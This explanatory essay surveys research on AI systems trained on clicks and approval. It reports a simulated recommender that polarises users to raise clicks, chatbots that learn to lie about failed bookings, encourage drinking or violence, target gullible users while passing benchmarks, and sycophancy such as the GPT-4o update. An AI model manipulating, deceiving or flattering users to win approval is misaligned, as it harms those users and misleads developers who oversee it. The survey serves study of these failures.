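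The researchers trained the system with Q-learning and tested it 10,000 times on each user. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it recommended mostly centrist and left-wing content to left-wing users, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it recommended mainly right-wing content, although they were unlikely to click on it. In the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing content, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users and largely gave the centrist what he already liked. The same three phases appeared with four users it had not been trained on.

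The break-even formula helps explain the timing. For the strong left user, each right-wing recommendation at first reduces expected clicks by 0.3. If it raised his chance of clicking on left-wing content from 40% to 44%, it would add 0.04 expected clicks to each later left-wing recommendation. It would then increase total clicks only if the horizon, counted from that recommendation, was longer than 8.5 steps, so polarising someone late in the session would leave too little time to make up the loss.

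The centrist's case makes the interpretation more convincing, because if the system had shown people unpopular content simply to learn more about them, it should have shown it to him too. A more direct check would be to train the same algorithm on partisan users whose opinions never change.

Tampering seems to have gained the system little. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a crude policy that recommends sources at random for the first third of the session and then sticks to whichever got the most clicks per recommendation. This policy earned similar rewards, although its random phase would also have polarised some users by accident. Yet repeated training kept leading to the tampering policy. Training to maximise reward will favour even a small gain, so a system may manipulate people even if doing so raises its reward only slightly. If the same were true of a real platform, it could stop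 manipulating users and lose little.

### Why remedies for reward tampering don't fit

The simulated recommender raised its score by changing the user, who is part of the environment, so that the user clicked more often. Its reward function stayed the same, with each click worth one point throughout. This differs from *reward tampering*, in which a system alters its own reward function to get a higher score, and for which researchers had already proposed remedies.

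Most of the proposed remedies stop a system from gaining by interfering with what it learns about the true reward. They assume that the hidden facts that define the true reward don't affect the situations the system later observes. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the equivalent facts here are the user's opinions, which affect every click. Removing the clicks from the record would satisfy the assumption but leave the system with nothing to learn the user's preferences from.

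Another remedy, which doesn't need this assumption, is to model a user's preferences at the start and reward the system for the clicks the model predicts, whatever the user actually does. The system would then gain nothing by changing her. But this amounts to initial reward and brings back the problem of lock-in. To update the model safely, developers would have to separate the changes the system caused from those that would have happened anyway. Carroll and others attempted this in earlier work on penalising a recommender for the shifts it causes.

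Kasirzadeh and Evans also suggest combining a myopic model that represents the user with long-horizon models that represent other groups, such as the people who make the content. This might reduce the incentive to change users, but wouldn't necessarily remove it. Training a model to build a singer's audience over several years would also reward it for changing what listeners like.

### From simulations to real platforms

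These simulations show that a system can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. A reward of one point per click and a long enough horizon may be enough. But the designers made the simulated users change in response to recommendations in ways that increased the system's reward, and real recommendations may not have this effect.

Evidence from people suggests that the answer depends on what the system would change. Liu and colleagues found that 23 minutes of slanted videos hardly moved people's views on policy. If political opinions move that slowly, the gain per step is small and the break-even horizon is long. The system would also have to detect that small gain among the other reasons people click. Habits seem a more realistic target. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use social media less, part of the reduction outlasted the payments. Each extra minute of use also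 counts directly towards engagement.

Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is highly simplified. It had three sources and sessions of 30 recommendations, and no user's opinions changed for reasons outside the service. They used a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, unlike the deep-learning versions used in industry. A large platform's system might miss a way of influencing people that increases its reward, even if this one would eventually find it.

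Public accounts show that platforms have trained recommenders for long-term results. Besides YouTube's work on session watch time and longer horizons, Facebook's engineers described a general system for applying reinforcement learning to its products in 2018. Carroll and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on using reinforcement learning to keep users returning to a very large short-video service. These accounts show what the companies wanted to increase, but not whether their systems did so by serving existing preferences or by changing them. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real recommenders discover harmful ways to influence users over the long term. The accounts are also too old to show how platforms train their recommenders in 2026.

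A platform could investigate this by randomly assigning new users to two versions of its recommender, one trained to maximise immediate clicks and the other to maximise use over several months. If the groups later chose differently from the same set of items, the platform would still need to check whether the changes produced by the long-term version made people use the service more.

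## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' approval?

Suppose a man asks a chatbot to book him a flight to New York, but the booking system is down. The chatbot could admit this and help him find another way to book. It could mention the terrible weather in New York and ask whether he is sure about going, and he may be grateful if he decides not to go. Or it could falsely tell him that it has booked the flight, and he will be pleased until he finds out that it hasn't.

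Suppose a user wants to book a trip with a chatbot's help. If the chatbot helps him book, it serves a preference he already has. If it talks him out of the trip, it changes what he wants, or at least what he plans to do. If it lies to him about whether he has a ticket, he still wants to go but has a false belief. If he gives a thumbs-up in each case, the developer's records look the same, and training on them favours whatever earns thumbs-ups most reliably.

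In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use the term *feedback gaming* for winning approval by means that don't serve the user. They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting effects, such as a change in someone's values. They think their chatbots were mostly exploiting flaws in how people give feedback, but accept that this can also be described mathematically as changing the user's reward function.

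A chatbot can game feedback without deceiving its users or changing their preferences. A man trying to stop drinking may, on a bad evening, approve of a chatbot that tells him to have a drink. The chatbot has given him what he wanted at that moment, but he may wish the next morning that it hadn't.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and tested it in four settings. In the first, users describe a problem such as gambling, theft or violence and say they strongly want to continue. In the second, users ask for a booking that always fails, but they can't see the error message. In the third, users ask whether to try something risky, such as smoking. In the fourth, they ask a political question that reveals their own views. The researchers divided these settings into 28 narrower situations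 and used a language model to write roughly 128,000 opening prompts.

Language models also played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to give more replies like those with thumbs-ups and fewer like those with thumbs-downs, let the new version talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. This process is similar to how a company might repeatedly deploy a chatbot, collect feedback and retrain it.

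Before this training, the chatbot almost always behaved well, apart from some of its advice on risky activities and a tendency to agree with users' politics. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful behaviour, which grew more extreme as training continued. It encouraged people who wanted to drink, steal or hurt someone, and sometimes told them how. It claimed that failed bookings had gone through. When users were unsure about a risky activity, it left out the dangers, which made them much more likely to go ahead. It also began to agree with even extreme political views.

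Most of this isn't preference change. The chatbot catered to desires and opinions that users already had, and it gave them false information about the bookings. The advice on risky activities comes closest, because those users hadn't yet decided. If a user went ahead, the simulation gave him a good experience, and he rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Training counted the ratings from both turns, so a first reply that encouraged him to smoke raised the score for the second. This is an influence incentive with a horizon of only two steps. But the chatbot influenced him by hiding the risks, so he may have acted on a false belief rather than acquired a new preference.

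The researchers also let one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and often expressed willingness to deceive him for his own benefit. Williams and colleagues are cautious about inferring intentions from this, because a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer.

### Singling out susceptible users

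Many people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist than be told to carry on gambling, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. A minority had profiles suggesting they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The rest had profiles suggesting independence, and they rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while advising everyone else properly. It also did this when the profiles gave cues other than gullibility.

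In the earlier example with Bob, the system averaged everyone's ratings and had to treat everyone alike. A chatbot that can tell two groups apart can choose a separate reply for each. If a fraction p of users is susceptible, its average approval is

p × (approval from susceptible users) + (1 − p) × (approval from everyone else).

The chatbot's reply to susceptible users affects only the first term, and the same reply maximises that term whether p is 2% or 50%. A smaller p means fewer examples to learn from and a smaller gain, but it doesn't protect these users.

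A small group of users can also supply a disproportionate share of the feedback. The researchers trained on the top-rated 6.25% of conversations. If all the conversations with the susceptible 2% of users had fallen in that group, those users would have supplied almost a third of the positive examples. Real users choose whether to give feedback, which could distort the sample in a similar way.

Standard tests would probably miss the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't differ. The benchmark questions contained nothing to suggest a susceptible user, so they didn't trigger the behaviour.

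The researchers found similar harmful behaviour after training three sizes of Gemma-2, a family of models from Google, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one model. The several safeguards they tried helped only partly. In the booking setting, screening out bad conversations stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is closer to preference change than to deception.

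These results came from conversations of one or two turns with simulated users. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made those users reward bad behaviour, and they accept that real bookings don't always fail and that risky activities don't reliably turn out well. They argue that the results still matter if even a few real people give feedback like this. They also point to a study by Wen and others, published at about the same time, in which training on feedback from human raters taught models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

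Horizons of up to ten steps did not significantly increase harmful behaviour compared with horizons of one or two steps. Williams and colleagues attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make longer-term manipulation more effective. That may happen, but the experiment doesn't support the theoretical argument that longer horizons make influence more rewarding.

### Training on hearts

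Meta has tried something similar with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a chatbot to win "Love" reactions, the hearts that people can attach to the Meta assistant's replies. They first trained a reward model on a million replies to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model on helpfulness and safety, giving hearts no weight in the first, a little in the second and more in the third.

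They randomly assigned users to the three versions. The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the aggressive version received 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive and bubbly tone. Both versions scored worse on safety than the version that ignored hearts, and helpfulness fell further as the weight on hearts increased. The heart model also tended to penalise justified refusals, since people rarely like being refused.

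Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a 28% increase means the aggressive version would earn roughly three more hearts for every 10,000 messages. About 9,987 of those messages would still get no heart, and a count of hearts doesn't measure whether the people who read them liked the new tone, disliked it or didn't notice it.

People often used the heart reaction to end a conversation warmly. When training gave too much weight to hearts, the model began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Such endings can prompt more hearts without satisfying anyone's preferences better, changing those preferences or deceiving anyone.

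Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with continued use. When the share of a new user's first-day messages that received hearts was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of still using the assistant in the second week were 8% higher. This doesn't show that getting more hearts makes people stay, since people who like the assistant from the start may both give hearts and come back. The experiment shows that training on approval can raise approval from real people, but not whether they had always liked a bubbly chatbot or came to like one by using it.

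### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the 27th, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

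The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

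This was OpenAI's own early assessment. Han and colleagues varied only the weight on hearts, so they could attribute the extra hearts to that weight. OpenAI changed several things at once, and its posts give no results for the feedback signal alone, so thumbs-ups may have caused most of the sycophancy or only some of it.

OpenAI's automated test results looked good before the release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The company had used approval both to train the model and to decide whether the training had worked. A model that has learned to win approval in ways that don't help people will tend to pass a test based on approval.

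The episode lasted only a few days, and OpenAI reported no measurements of what users wanted before or afterwards. It is strong evidence that people can approve of a model in a trial even if its developer later judges the model to be bad for them. But it isn't evidence that the model changed anyone's preferences, because many people already enjoy agreement, as participants did when Cheng and colleagues showed them flattering advice.

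Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy before each release, to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In its first post on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would revise how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

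Measuring long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people soon tire of. But it also lengthens the horizon, which can reward a system for changing its users. Alice was also satisfied in the long term, after her assistant soothed her until she stopped worrying about her diet. Whether the new measure is safer depends on when OpenAI asks people and how they have changed by then.

### When users regret the advice

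Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published evidence on how ratings relate to what people do next. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading the conversations themselves. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*, and say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or did afterwards.

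Severe cases were rare. A serious risk of false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, typically because Claude had validated something the user already suspected. For value judgements, the rate was one in 2,100. An example is a user who repeatedly asks Claude whether her partner is a bad person and accepts its answer. For actions, the rate was one in 6,000. Moderate cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

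The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

This doesn't show that people liked the risky part. They may have been grateful for a long, sympathetic conversation and rated it highly despite the bad advice. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who press the button may also differ from those who don't. Sharma and colleagues conclude only that if users had noticed these risks and disliked them, the ratings should have shown it.

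Conversations got substantially fewer thumbs-ups than average when there were signs that the harm had actually happened, either because users had taken harmful actions or because they had adopted value judgements. Some users had sent a romantic interest or a relative a message that Claude had written, then come back to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. Part of the difference comes from the method, because the classifier often recognised these cases by the user's regret, and people who express regret tend to give worse ratings.

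Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations higher than average. Some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of conspiracy theories that Claude had confirmed, and most still believed the theories. Asking users later would therefore miss someone who still thinks his neighbours are spying on him, though it would catch someone who regrets a text message. A rating from someone whose mind the conversation has changed resembles final reward, which uses a person's changed preferences to judge the process that changed them.

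The value judgements are the closest of the three to preferences. In the main sample of 1.5 million conversations, the researchers found no clear case in which someone had adopted a judgement that went against her values. But they could detect such a case only if she recognised it and said so in the same conversation, which is unlikely if her values have shifted.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this is due to newer models, different users or a greater willingness to confide in Claude. Users may also complain less about simple mistakes as models become more capable, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

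### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) observes that sycophancy often increases during training on human preferences, and argues that flaws in the feedback can teach a model to put agreement before accuracy. How much this matters depends on how strongly people's judgements favour agreement.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta measured this in three public collections of human comparisons between replies. They separated appropriate agreement, such as confirming a correct fact, from agreement with a claim that needs correcting. They used a language model to grade the replies, and its grades matched those of human judges about 92% of the time.

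The preference for agreement was weak in all three collections. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own questions, is the closest of the three to feedback from ordinary users. There, the winning reply was more agreeable than the loser in 28% of comparisons and less agreeable in 20%, a difference of about 8 percentage points. The difference was 11 points in a collection where paid workers played the part of users, and only 1.5 points in one where annotators from five countries compared replies for a project on diverse values.

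Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these data don't support the simple story that people reward flattery and models learn to flatter. They found that the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. This pattern fits the three collections combined better than it fits Chatbot Arena alone. In Arena, the gap in favour of agreement was 23 points when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, compared with 14 when they made valid factual claims. Someone who describes a row with his sister, for example, may want support most when he is in the wrong.

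A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of the Arena comparisons. In the Bradley-Terry model, that means its score was only about 0.36 points higher. But if two replies differed only in how agreeable they were, a chatbot that fully maximised the score would give the more agreeable one every time, just as it always told Alice to keep to her diet. In practice, replies differ in many ways and developers limit how far training can move a model, so the effect should be smaller.

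Sycophancy can also come from what a model is told about the user, not only from training on approval. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before the user's question, 14 models became on average 7 percentage points more likely to agree when they shouldn't, without any further training. OpenAI also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. This complicates the company's plan to offer more personalisation after the GPT-4o episode. Letting people choose a blunter personality might reduce flattery, but giving the model a detailed picture of each user might increase it.

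### How developers use feedback now

OpenAI didn't promise to stop training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It wrote in its posts that these are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and that user approval is one of several things it rewards. Han and colleagues likewise recommend combining hearts with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, warning that hearts alone would give too much weight to a positive tone. Both accounts date from 2025, so the balance may differ in current models.

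Sharma and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers now often add training material generated from written principles, but that human feedback is still central. They say the high ratings for risky conversations are a problem if developers train reward models on them, but they do not say that Anthropic does this.

They did test one reward model of the kind developers use, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies, they generated 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the reward model to select from varying numbers of them. If the reward model scored disempowering answers higher, as users tended to, then selecting from more answers should have made disempowering ones more common. Their frequency changed little, so the reward model didn't reproduce the pattern in the users' ratings, but it didn't reliably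 steer Claude away from such answers either.

Replacing human approval with an automated judge doesn't necessarily prevent inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; among values picked at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. They recommend checking preference data for the kinds of claim where people wrongly reward agreement, then adjusting the mix of data before training.

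Anthropic says that sycophancy has declined across generations of its models, but that reducing it further won't be enough, because users often ask Claude to decide for them and it does. The company's safeguards mostly examine single exchanges, so they can miss patterns that build up over weeks. Outsiders can check little of this because the companies hold the conversations and usually choose the research questions. Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data.

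## Can a system simply keep up with changing preferences?

A reward model goes out of date as people's preferences change, so the obvious remedy is to update it often. A music service that retrains every night can adjust within days when a listener moves from pop to jazz. This reduces reward lock-in, since the system doesn't keep optimizing for anyone's old preferences for long.

But a system can follow a change in preferences without determining whether it caused the change. If one listener moves to jazz because she has joined a band, and another because the service kept putting jazz at the top of her screen, a service that keeps up perfectly will play jazz to both.

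### Learning from the next message

Recommenders can retrain on every click, but few chatbot users rate the replies they get. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use something far more plentiful, which is whatever the user types next. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only a yes or a no. The chatbot answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she asked for yes or no only. Their method turns this complaint into training in four steps:

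1. The model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the program records how probable the model made each token.
2. The user sends her next message.
3. The program adds that message to the original prompt, labelled as a future message from the user, and has the same model recalculate the probability of every token in its original answer.
4. The program adjusts the model to make the tokens that gained probability more likely in future, and the tokens that lost probability less likely.

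The size of the adjustment depends on a score for each token:

A = ln(probability with the user's message / probability without it).

If the first word after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.05 after it, its score would be ln 0.1, or about −2.3. The probability of "YES" would hardly change, so the model would keep that word. The method needs no ratings or reward model. It relies on the model often being able to correct an answer after a complaint, and trains it to give the corrected kind of answer from the start.

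When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the probabilities barely change, so the model learns almost nothing. It also learns nothing from a user who dislikes the answer and closes the window without replying.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether the method could follow a change in preference. They had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, write summaries for a simulated user, played by a larger model that also judged the results. When the user wanted concise, casual answers suitable for a beginner, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200. In another run, they reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, for example from concise and casual to detailed and professional, and the model quickly reversed what it had learned.

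They also gave a larger model three compatible preferences in turn, for 500 interactions each, and it kept the earlier ones while learning the later ones. One of the simulated users they wrote dislikes filler praise such as "Good question". So learning from replies could make a chatbot less flattering, if its users object to flattery.

The researchers reversed the simulated user's preference by rewriting its instructions, and nothing the chatbot wrote could have reversed it. The test therefore shows that the method can follow a change in preference, but not whether it would cause one. The simulated user's role was also to give feedback, whereas a real person may put up with long answers for months without mentioning them.

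### Why updating can't detect influence

Kleine Buening and colleagues show in an appendix that, under idealised assumptions, their method maximises the user's hidden reward function. They assume that the user tends to choose the replies that serve her best, and that the model interprets those replies as an ideal statistician would. But she replies after reading the model's answer, so if the answer has changed what she wants, her reply expresses her new preference. Training then uses that preference as the standard, much as final reward does.

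A woman who likes short answers may start asking for longer ones because her chatbot's answers gradually got longer and she became used to the detail. Another woman may ask for longer answers because she has started a law degree. If both send the same message after the same conversation, the method makes the same adjustment. Asking them whether they really want longer answers wouldn't help, because both would sincerely give the same reply. They differ in what they would have wanted if the answers had stayed short, which can't be found in any log of their conversations.

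The developer would need a randomised comparison with a version that keeps its answers short. Collecting more conversations wouldn't help, because they would all come from people who had already used the chatbot.

Updating can also strengthen a change that the system started. The first woman's request produces longer answers, which may accustom her to still more detail and lead to another request. A frozen reward model would have prevented this, but the law student would also have kept getting short answers. Unlearning an outdated preference helps when someone has simply changed her mind. But a difference between what she wanted in January and what she wants in June may be the first sign that the chatbot changed her, and a developer who saves only the latest version of the model has no record from January to compare.

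Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not by itself distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones. They worry mainly about users who deliberately steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and suggest adding principles to the prompt the model uses to reconsider its answer. One such principle could be to disregard requests for more flattery. That would stop one known kind of harmful drift, whoever started it, but it wouldn't help with requests for detail, which are harmless when the law student makes them but may be a sign of influence when the other woman does.

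### More use without a change in taste

Updating also assumes that new behaviour reveals a new preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love the chips or may be hoping that somebody will take them away.

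They model a user with two selves. Her considered self decides whether to open an app and when she has had enough. Her impulsive self reacts to each video, and if a video appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next one without making a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Their model uses four quantities:

- v is the average value of a video to her considered self while it is still interested.
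- W is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one video takes.
- q is the chance, after each video, that her considered self wants another.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to her impulsive self. They call this *moreishness*.

A session has two parts. While her considered self is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) videos on average and gains v − W from each. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to hook her. This second part lasts p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each one costs her W. So

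average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit to her = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows what happens when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Average session | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.8 | 0 | 5 videos | 5 |
| Videos that stay interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 videos | 10 |
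| Videos that are harder to stop watching | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 videos | 0 |

Both changes double her viewing, but the first also doubles the benefit she gets from it, while the second leaves her no better off than if she had never opened the app. A platform that records only session length can't tell which change it has caused. The platform in this model aims to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it treats time spent watching as a measure of what they want.

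Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can raise only moreishness, sessions are longest exactly when the user's benefit falls to zero. If the videos become any more moreish, she stops coming. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, with no warning in the data. But if the more gripping videos are also more worthwhile, some increase in moreishness can benefit her before the extra viewing outweighs the gain.

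The user wants the same thing from her time throughout the table, and only the videos differ. But if a system kept updating its picture of her, its estimate of her appetite for videos would double. Kleinberg and colleagues also note that their model, unlike formal models of addiction, leaves out the possibility that watching changes her. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that this effect matters for social media, where use today raised use later. When viewing rises on a real platform, the cause may therefore be better videos, videos that are harder to stop watching, a changed viewer, or all three.

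The platform can learn more from a user's decision to come back than from the length of her visits, because in the model she opens the app only when she expects to benefit overall. This assumes that she predicts her own lapses accurately and that she opens the app deliberately. Both assumptions fail for someone who reaches for her phone at every red light.

### What users must do to steer the system

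Users could try to correct what the system has learned about their preferences by refusing what they don't want to be shown again. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how much foresight this takes.

In one of Shirali's examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging but distracting. Her considered self decides whether to accept a suggestion, and her impulsive self then determines how long she listens. The service is designed to maximise listening time. If she listens to the singer's songs for 30 minutes and to calm music for 10, the service will suggest the singer unless she accepts those songs less than a third of the time.

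She gives up some pleasure each time she refuses one of the singer's songs. Suppose an accepted suggestion of calm music is worth 10 points to her and one of the singer's songs is worth 8. The hardest case for her is when so many other listeners want the singer that the service suggests those songs by default. She can accept them every time and earn 8 points per suggestion, or refuse the first one, earn nothing for it, and earn 10 points for each suggestion after that. One refusal is enough because, in the model, nobody who prefers the singer ever refuses.

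Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much weight she gives to the future. If her discount factor is γ, her effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. She will refuse only if this horizon is longer than

r_calm / (r_calm − r_singer),

where r is the value of each kind of music to her. With values of 10 and 8, she has to look more than 5 steps ahead. If the singer were worth 9.5, she would have to look more than 20 steps ahead, because each later suggestion would gain her only half a point and it would take many of them to make up for the refusal. If she looks less far ahead than this, she accepts the singer every time. Her listening record then looks just like that of a devoted fan.

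A button for showing disinterest would make this easier, even if pressing it took a little effort. She could use it to steer the service and still accept the singer's songs almost a third of the time, instead of giving them up completely. If pressing the button took away half a point, the horizon she needs would fall from 5 steps to about 3.9. It would fall further if the tempting music kept her listening only slightly longer than the calm music, because she could then accept more of it while still signalling that she wants something else.

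Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them, that their interests stay fixed within a session, and that the service knows how each kind of user behaves. The same woman may still want the singer in a different session, when she relaxes in the evening. If the service updated its estimate of her preferences after every session, it might treat each evening as a change of taste and each morning as a change back. But she has had the same two preferences all along, one for when she is working and one for when she is not.

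The button lets her correct the service when it is wrong about what she already wants. But if the service had made her a fan of the singer, she would have no reason to press it, so the button wouldn't reveal the service's influence.

### Asking again later

If people's behaviour in the moment is misleading, developers could ask for their judgement later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried this with a browser extension. It asked people to rate a chatbot's reply soon after conversations on certain everyday topics, such as travel, shopping or homework. When a person later opened an email that seemed related, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed them the old conversation and asked them to rate the reply again.

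Eight people used it for two weeks. The extension recorded 182 conversations, and participants gave both ratings for 71 of them, with an average gap of 44 hours. There is no single rate of disagreement, because people rated several qualities separately:

| Quality | Ratings that changed, out of 71 | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 (76%) | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 (56%) | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 (41%) | 0 | 29 |
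| Accuracy | 23 (32%) | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 (21%) | 15 | 0 |

Almost all of these patterns point towards a less favourable view, but only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.045). With five qualities tested, one result at that level could easily be chance. If 29 independent ratings of clarity had all moved in the same direction, the p-value would have been far below the reported 0.068. Presumably the evidence is so weak because the test compared people rather than conversations, and only a few people account for most of the changes.

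Some of the changes may also be noise, since people rarely give the same answer twice. If the first ratings were near the top of the five-point scale, noise alone would produce more falls than rises. To find out how much of the change came from events, researchers could ask some participants to rate a conversation again before anything relevant had happened.

The interviews suggest that many revisions were corrections. One participant relied on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy and confidently passed it on to colleagues, until one of them pointed out that the policy was no longer in force. She had wanted accurate information all along and later learned that she hadn't got it. Another participant raised his ratings after reading several papers on his school project's topic. A third said that repeatedly answering the same questions had made her notice how readily the chatbot affirmed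 her, so the survey itself may have changed how she judged it.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether later ratings reflect better judgement, different expectations or *hindsight bias*, the tendency to believe afterwards that you knew all along. Their extension only collected ratings, and they didn't train a chatbot on them.

### Training on simulated hindsight

Waiting for real consequences is slow, and in some cases it would mean letting people come to harm. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the consequences instead.

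In the main setting, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop's chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. If she rates the conversation as soon as it ends, the chatbot can raise its rating by claiming that a television has 8K when it doesn't. RLHS adds two steps before the rating. A simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model acting as a *world model* simulates what happens next, including whether the television meets the requirement. The evaluator then rates the conversation knowing the outcome.

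An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, which the chatbot can influence. The world model simulates the actual outcome and can do so from the facts, without using what the chatbot said, so the chatbot no longer raises its rating by lying about the resolution. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot can't cause them by misleading the customer.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models on comparisons made by a larger model that played the customer. They scored each outcome from the customer's point of view: −1 for a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, with the top score for the cheapest suitable one. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered this score to below zero, while training on simulated hindsight raised both.

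They then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people recruited online. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, chose whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
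| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (buyers returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. Real people took part, but they made imaginary purchases and learned the outcome within minutes. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations.

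### When hindsight corrects an error and when it reflects influence

The researchers told each participant what to want, and the chatbot could not change that requirement. Liang and colleagues also hold the user's preferences constant in their mathematical definitions. A later rating can therefore differ from an earlier one because the person has learned something, but not because her preferences have changed.

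A real shopper might want a cheap television for a small kitchen. If the chatbot persuades her that she needs 8K and sells her an 8K television, she will see in hindsight that it has 8K and be pleased with it. Simulating the outcome doesn't help here, because the chatbot has changed the standard by which she judges it. Even if the world model has no access to the conversation, the evaluator rates the outcome with the conversation in mind, using any new standard she took from it.

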